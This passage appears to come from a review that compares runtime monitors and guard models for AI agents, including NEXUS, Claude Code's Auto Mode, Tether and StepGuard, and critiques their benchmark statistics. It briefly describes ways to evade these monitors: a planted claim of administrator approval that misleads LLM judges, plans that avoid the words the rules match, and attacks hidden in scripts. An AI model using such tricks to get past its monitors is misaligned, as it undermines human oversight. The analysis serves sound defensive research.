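| *R-Judge* | 301 | 270 | 0.69 |
| Labelled actions in OSGuard, counting only "unsafe" as harmful | 128 | 196 | 0.57 |

An F1 of 0.85 would be a strong result on the OSGuard actions, but on the NEXUS plans it would be lower than the F1 from flagging everything. F1 scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, and a test report should give the F1 from flagging everything next to the monitor's.

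### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rarer, a smaller share of a monitor's alarms are real. Suppose one run in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but also flags 5 percent of harmless runs (its false-positive rate). In 10,000 runs, it raises one true alarm and about 500 false ones (9,999 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in 500 is real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. Benchmarks are far too small to confirm a rate that low. If a monitor raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

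A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In this example, it is worth having if preventing one attack matters more than avoiding 500 unnecessary interruptions. That could easily be true if each interruption is a quick confirmation before a large payment, but not if each one ends an hour's work.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefit of catching failures against the harm of false alarms, using simulated robots that failed 11 to 14 percent of their tasks. A failed attempt wasted some time, while an unnecessary reset meant starting again. Even with a detector that recognised every failure immediately, resets did more harm than good once false alarms exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the main tests none was shown to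 be better than never intervening. Some were better on a weakened robot that failed more often.

### What a test report should state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on monitors that block tool calls. It has four parts:

- the language of the rules, the facts they rely on, and the data that the monitor assumes is trustworthy
- the target rates for missed violations and wrongly blocked calls
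- whether the agent can tell that a call was blocked, with paired reruns that can reveal changes in its behaviour
- for any statistical guarantee, the cases used for calibration, the reason to expect similar cases in use, and the amount of tampering the guarantee can withstand

Ray also recommends reporting task success and total cost when blocks change the agent's behaviour, and saying when a guarantee holds only because the monitor blocks everything. The standard doesn't require reporting how often attacks are expected, which an operator also needs to know to estimate how many alarms will be real.

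## How monitors score against one another

A fair comparison tests two monitors on the same cases and gives them the same information. Few studies do both, and the researchers who built one of the monitors usually also chose the test.

### Rules alone against rules with a risk score

Hossain and colleagues compared NEXUS, which combines rules, an argument inspector and a risk score, with a rules-only version. The last column gives the F1 of a monitor that flags every case.

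| Test set | Rule-only F1 | NEXUS F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 synthetic plans | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.892 |
| 200 plans with and without a prompt injection | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| 564 R-Judge records | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.69 |
| 352 AgentHarm tasks | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.667 |
| 200 "stress" plans | – | 0.881 | 0.904 |

NEXUS scores below the flag-everything monitor on two of the five sets. On the synthetic plans it scores only slightly higher, because 103 of the 128 plans are harmful. NEXUS clearly beats this baseline on only one set from outside the paper, R-Judge.

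The paper's results by type of harm conflict with the tie on the synthetic plans, where it reports that NEXUS and the rule-only version made the same decision on every plan. On the 19 plans that access sensitive data, NEXUS catches all 19, while the rule-only version has an F1 of 0.273, which corresponds to catching three. On the nine plans that escalate over several steps, NEXUS catches three and the rule-only version none. Across all types, NEXUS catches 97 harmful plans and the rule-only version 78. With one false alarm, 78 detections give an F1 of 0.857, below the 0.892 for flagging everything. The breakdown adds up correctly for NEXUS and for the risk score alone, so the error is probably in either the rule-only version's breakdown or its overall result. If the breakdown is right, the argument inspector matters much more than the tie suggests.

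NEXUS has a clearer advantage over its rule-only version in choosing among its four responses, with 64.1 percent of choices correct compared with 36.7 percent. But the published dataset labels 235 of its 428 plans as ones to block, so a monitor that always blocked would be right about 55 percent of the time. That is far better than the rule-only version and only nine percentage points worse than NEXUS.

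An overlap between the paper's data sets also casts some doubt on the 64.1 percent. The training and test sets together contain all 428 plans, so the 63 validation plans that Hossain and colleagues used to set the thresholds must also belong to one of those sets. If they came from the test set, the 64.1 percent was partly measured on plans used to set the thresholds.

The prompt-injection set can't be used to rank these monitors, because each harmful plan contains an unsafe step that its harmless counterpart lacks, and the risk score alone classified all 200 plans correctly. NEXUS did slightly worse than its own rules because the argument inspector wrongly flagged a routine clean-up of temporary files. Hossain and colleagues describe this test as a check of robustness, not as evidence that NEXUS is better.

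### Why NEXUS does so well on R-Judge

On R-Judge, NEXUS scores 0.861 and the rule-only version 0.849, a small difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The test statistic implies that the two versions gave different verdicts on only eight records, with NEXUS right on seven and the rule-only version right on one.

The lead also depends on a rule that responds to a specific R-Judge record, in which the user wants a guest to have access to a smart lock from 2 to 3 pm and the agent grants permanent access. NEXUS missed this at first. Hossain and colleagues then added a check to the argument inspector that flags access marked as permanent, recurring or indefinite, which raised the F1 from 0.848 to 0.861. Without it, NEXUS would have scored slightly below its own rules. The check is sensible, but a rule that addresses a known failure needs a test on new records, and the p-value doesn't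 account for this.

Comparing NEXUS with the generic temporal rules that Kekatos and colleagues ran on the same benchmark raises a larger puzzle. The published precision and recall for NEXUS give an approximate false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 86.4% | About 16% |
| Five generic temporal rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |

NEXUS flags more than three times as large a share of the unsafe records as Kekatos and colleagues' monitor, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues attribute their monitor's low detection rate to R-Judge's focus on harmful content, and they expect other rule-based checks on single calls to do no better. Several differences between the studies could explain why NEXUS did far better.

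The generic rules check the verbs in tools' names but not the arguments. NEXUS checks both and has a rule for sensitive data, so it can flag an agent that reads private records, which none of the generic rules covers.

The studies also prepared the data differently. Kekatos and colleagues fixed their word lists before they measured any outcomes, and a later correction of two errors didn't change the R-Judge results. Hossain and colleagues had to convert each record into a plan, using keyword tables to label tools as sensitive or irreversible. A table that fits R-Judge's tools well can separate many safe records from unsafe ones without any analysis of what happened. Hossain and colleagues used the same tables for AgentHarm, where NEXUS flagged 68 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 16 percent on R-Judge. AgentHarm's harmless tasks resemble harmful ones by design, so some increase was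 likely, but the low false-alarm rate did not carry over.

In R-Judge, 73 records contain only conversation and no tool calls. Hossain and colleagues gave these a placeholder step in place of a plan. NEXUS's F1 was lower on the 491 records with a real plan (0.832) than on the full set, so the 73 placeholder records raised its overall score even though they contain almost nothing for a plan monitor to inspect.

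*StepGuard* tested many language models that read the full R-Judge records, and their F1 ranged from 0.105 for the content filter Llama Guard 3 to 0.924 for GPT-5.4. With 0.861, NEXUS would rank close to the best models, even though it can't judge whether advice is wrong or a message is misleading. Its score is good evidence that tool names and arguments in R-Judge are related to the safety labels, but weak evidence that NEXUS would recognise unsafe behaviour with tools its keyword tables don't cover. Neither study ran the other's monitor, so the cause of the gap in scores is uncertain. A list of the NEXUS rules that fired on each record would show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

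### NEXUS against GPT-4o

For the stress set, Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 plans that avoid the words used in NEXUS's rules. They gave the same plans to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that is now several generations old.

| | NEXUS | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.881 | 0.956 |
| Correct choice among four responses | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Typical delay per plan | 0.2 ms | About 1,200 ms |

The judge is clearly more accurate than the other monitor. Because 165 of the 200 plans are harmful, flagging every plan would give an F1 score of 0.904, and only the judge beats that. Blocking would be the right response for 35.5 percent of the plans. Both monitors do better than always blocking, GPT-4o by a wider margin.

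NEXUS's true F1 may be even lower. The headline figures imply that it caught 155 harmful plans, the table of its responses shows 142, and the reported 21.2 percent rate of allowing harmful plans implies 130. The last count matches the reported accuracy of 74.5 percent, lies near the middle of the published confidence interval, and gives an F1 of 0.836. All three counts give a lower F1 than the flag-everything baseline.

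The test puts NEXUS at a disadvantage by design, because the plans avoid the words its rules match. An operator who writes rules for a known set of tools would expect better results. But an attacker would avoid the same words, so the test is relevant to security.

The speeds differ by a factor of almost 6,000, but how much this matters depends on how often the monitor runs. A single 1.2-second check of a plan would hardly matter in a task that lasts several minutes, but if the judge checked each of 100 tool calls, it would add two minutes.

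Hossain and colleagues suggest combining the two, with fast rules as a first filter. In the table of responses, NEXUS allowed 42 of the 200 plans, 23 of which were harmful. A judge that reviewed only those 42 plans, about a fifth of the total, could catch some of the 23. It wouldn't correct NEXUS's 16 false alarms, because it would never review the plans that NEXUS stopped.

### How Claude Code's Auto Mode works

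Auto Mode is a widely used judge for the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but people who receive many such requests stop reading them carefully. Auto Mode replaces most of these requests with a language model that decides for the user and is meant to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic has since made Auto Mode the default for individual and team plans.

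A run in Auto Mode has two layers of protection, which Claude Almanac, a guide to the product, describes:

1. Before the agent reads a tool result, a scanner searches it for hostile instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text but doesn't block the result.
2. Before a call runs, a fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and blocks when in doubt.
3. A second stage then contributes to the final decision.

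The judge doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, as *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* notes, so instructions planted in a file can't reach it directly. But in the bank example, the judge also couldn't tell whether a payee's account number came from the account history or from a stranger's email, because both are tool results.

Users can adjust which sites and storage count as their own environment, the rules for blocking, and the exceptions. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's evaluation, lists more than 20 default blocking rules and reports the error rates that Anthropic published.

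| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets through harmful actions that the first stage would have stopped. Over 10,000 calls, it cuts unnecessary interruptions from 850 to 40, which explains why Anthropic accepts more misses. The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

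For many users, the alternative to Auto Mode is reviewing commands themselves. Hyrax reports a test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *Trident*'s estimate of the risk from careless approvals assumed that users would wrongly approve one malicious request in ten, but these testers approved more than eight in ten. Users may review requests about unusual payments more carefully than a long series of shell commands, but the result is a serious problem for any monitor that relies on user confirmation.

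Another test produced very different results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects a command affected and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus, with human checks, judged 253 of the agent's actions and decided that 142 should be blocked. Auto Mode missed 115 of those 142 (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the other 111 (19.8 percent).

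Auto Mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7 percent on synthetic leaks to 81.0 percent on actions that exceed the agent's authority, so none of these numbers is its miss rate in general. A leak to an unknown site is easy to recognise from the command. But when a user asks the agent to clean up one server, even a person often can't tell whether the user also meant the others, and the answer depends on the labeller's view of what the request allowed.

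### Tether against Auto Mode

Sistla and colleagues compared Auto Mode with Tether, their monitor, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and checks its system calls. They replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks. Auto Mode used Claude Sonnet 5 and ran once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
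|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
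| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. On MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, Tether is far better on both measures. On LinuxArena, which covers software engineering, Auto Mode with the policy misses two attacks but stops only a third as many harmless runs as Tether. An operator who is more concerned about interruptions than about a 1.4 percent miss rate might prefer Auto Mode there.

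The 0.4 percent false alarm rate in Anthropic's evaluation is for single calls, while the rates here are for whole runs, which stop if any call triggers a block. If each call had an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, a run of 25 calls would have a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. That is close to the default version's average of 9.7 percent, though its rate was 35.3 percent on one benchmark and 5.7 percent on the other.

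Counting whole runs can also overstate how well a monitor that blocks often detects harm, because it may stop a harmful run at a harmless step. Default Auto Mode stopped more than a third of the harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest, so some of its 173 catches there may have been accidental.

Tether's clearest advantage is in detecting attacks hidden inside scripts, which neither version of Auto Mode detected. Auto Mode also applied the policy inconsistently, sometimes allowing requests to sites that weren't on the approved list, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

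The choice of runs favours Tether. Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether could capture and interpret every action. This excludes attacks whose harm lies in the content of a permitted change, which a language model might recognise. If 28 of 100 attacks were of this kind, Tether would catch only the other 72. Default Auto Mode, with its 91.6 percent catch rate, would catch about 66 of those 72 and would match Tether if it also caught six of the 28. The test can't show which monitor would catch more attacks overall, because the benchmarks' actual mix of attacks and Auto Mode's success on the excluded ones are unknown.

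The policy also gives Tether an advantage. A language model drafted its rules, and the researchers refined them on runs from the benchmarks until the rules no longer stopped too many harmless runs. The researchers also set the approved sites and sensitive files for each task from the task's description, without using information about the attacks. Auto Mode's default rules were not adapted to the benchmarks in this way.

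Adding the policy to Auto Mode's instructions corrects only part of this imbalance. Auto Mode received the rules in Tether's formal notation with a short explanation, and plain English might have worked better. It also had no record of system calls. Testing a judge that had both the policy and a list of the files and sites each command used would separate the value of Tether's exact rules from that of its extra information, but Sistla and colleagues didn't run that test.

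The comparison supports using system calls to enforce rules about files and network access, particularly for agents that run scripts, but it doesn't support replacing judges with formal rules for attacks that depend on content. Even within its scope, where Tether made 344 detections without a miss, its true miss rate could still be almost 1 percent.

### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

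Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The judges included open models, closed models and models built as guards, and their AUC ranged from .660 to .858.

Few of the differences between the judges are reliable. Ray compared the other 22 judges with Gemma 2 9B, which had an AUC of .813. If the judges were equally good and the comparisons independent, 22 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level would have about a 68 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. After correcting for this, Ray found no judge reliably better than Gemma. Only Llama 3.1 8B was reliably worse, and that difference was not significant under a second correction method (p = 0.062).

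The judges may still differ in quality. The test could typically detect only differences in AUC of at least about .104, and no judge was shown to be within .05 of Gemma. There were only 35 attackers' goals, so each one accounts for almost 3 percentage points of a judge's miss rate. However, judges with more parameters didn't always score higher.

The test is also weak evidence of how well the judges would assess actions, because they read only short instructions, without the tool calls, their arguments or the history of the run. A judge with the full context might do much better.

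In a second experiment, Ray tried to mislead the judges by adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With a threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, so each of the eight missed 7 to 21 more of the attackers' 35 goals. A judge's average accuracy on untampered text is therefore a poor guide to its security. A rule that requires an approval record from a trusted system would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on claims in the text.

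### Three guard models in a running agent

In closed-loop tests, *StepGuard* compares guard models that check each call before it runs. The paper's own model, also called StepGuard, has 4 billion parameters. The others include TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, and ShieldAgent, another open model for judging agents' behaviour, each with 7 billion parameters.

StepGuard was trained on synthetic runs that share the same history up to a risky step and then diverge. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it continues safely. Other examples show harmless uses of the same tools, so that the model doesn't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

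All the guards protected the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded and "tasks" is the share of harmless tasks completed. For AgentHarm, the first number is instead a score for harmful behaviour, where lower is better.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks / tasks | AgentDyn: attacks / tasks | AgentHarm: harm / tasks | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
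| None | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8 / 70.9% | – |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4 / 58.4% | 916 ms |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1% / 85.3% | 20.0% / 70.0% | 1.3 / 18.7% | 896 ms |
| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4 / 52.8% | 600 ms |

StepGuard allows fewer attacks than TS-Guard on all three benchmarks, but the agent also completes fewer harmless tasks with it. The difference in completed tasks is small on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's published task rates are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, which would make the gap there two tasks. On AgentHarm, the task success rate is 5.6 percentage points lower with StepGuard, and the harm score is 2.0 points lower. An operator choosing between the two would have to weigh the harm from missed attacks against the harm from failed tasks.

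A guard's accuracy on recorded actions can be a poor predictor of its effect on a running agent. In the static comparison, ShieldAgent recognised 96.4 percent of unsafe actions but only 42.3 percent of safe ones, which suggests it would stop nearly every attack and much useful work. It did both on AgentHarm, where the agent completed only 18.7 percent of harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, however, 18.1 percent of attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without a guard.

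StepGuard's training corrects for this kind of imbalance by giving more weight to whichever type of action, safe or unsafe, the model is judging less accurately. Compared with the same training without it, the correction reduced false alarms and raised task success from 85.3 to 90.7 percent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 66.7 percent on AgentDyn. The share of successful attacks rose by only 0.3 percentage points on each.

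StepGuard is also about a third faster per call than its two rivals. On AgentDojo, it averaged 4.22 checks per task, which together took 2.5 seconds, or 7.2 percent of the task's time. It is still thousands of times slower than NEXUS, so an operator might skip StepGuard for calls that simple rules can settle.

The ranking of monitors depends on the type of harm. *ToolSafe* supplies two sets of labelled tool calls, one based on AgentDojo and one on AgentHarm. StepGuard is more accurate than TS-Guard on the AgentDojo set (95.7 versus 91.7 percent) but less accurate on the AgentHarm set (73.8 versus 76.2 percent). Most of the synthetic runs used to train StepGuard involve indirect prompt injection, and few involve users who openly ask for harm. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to the training data for a separate version of the model raised its accuracy on the AgentHarm set by 8.3 percentage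 points. Part of the gap between guards therefore comes from their training data rather than their design.

The difference was larger outside the benchmarks that guard developers commonly use. The researchers manually checked and labelled 100 complete runs from an Nvidia dataset, half of them unsafe. StepGuard classified 82 correctly and TS-Guard 56. StepGuard's F1 was 0.830, while TS-Guard's was 0.436, lower than the 0.667 that flagging every run would achieve. This test suits StepGuard better because it was trained on both complete runs and pending calls, whereas TS-Guard is built to judge one call at a time.
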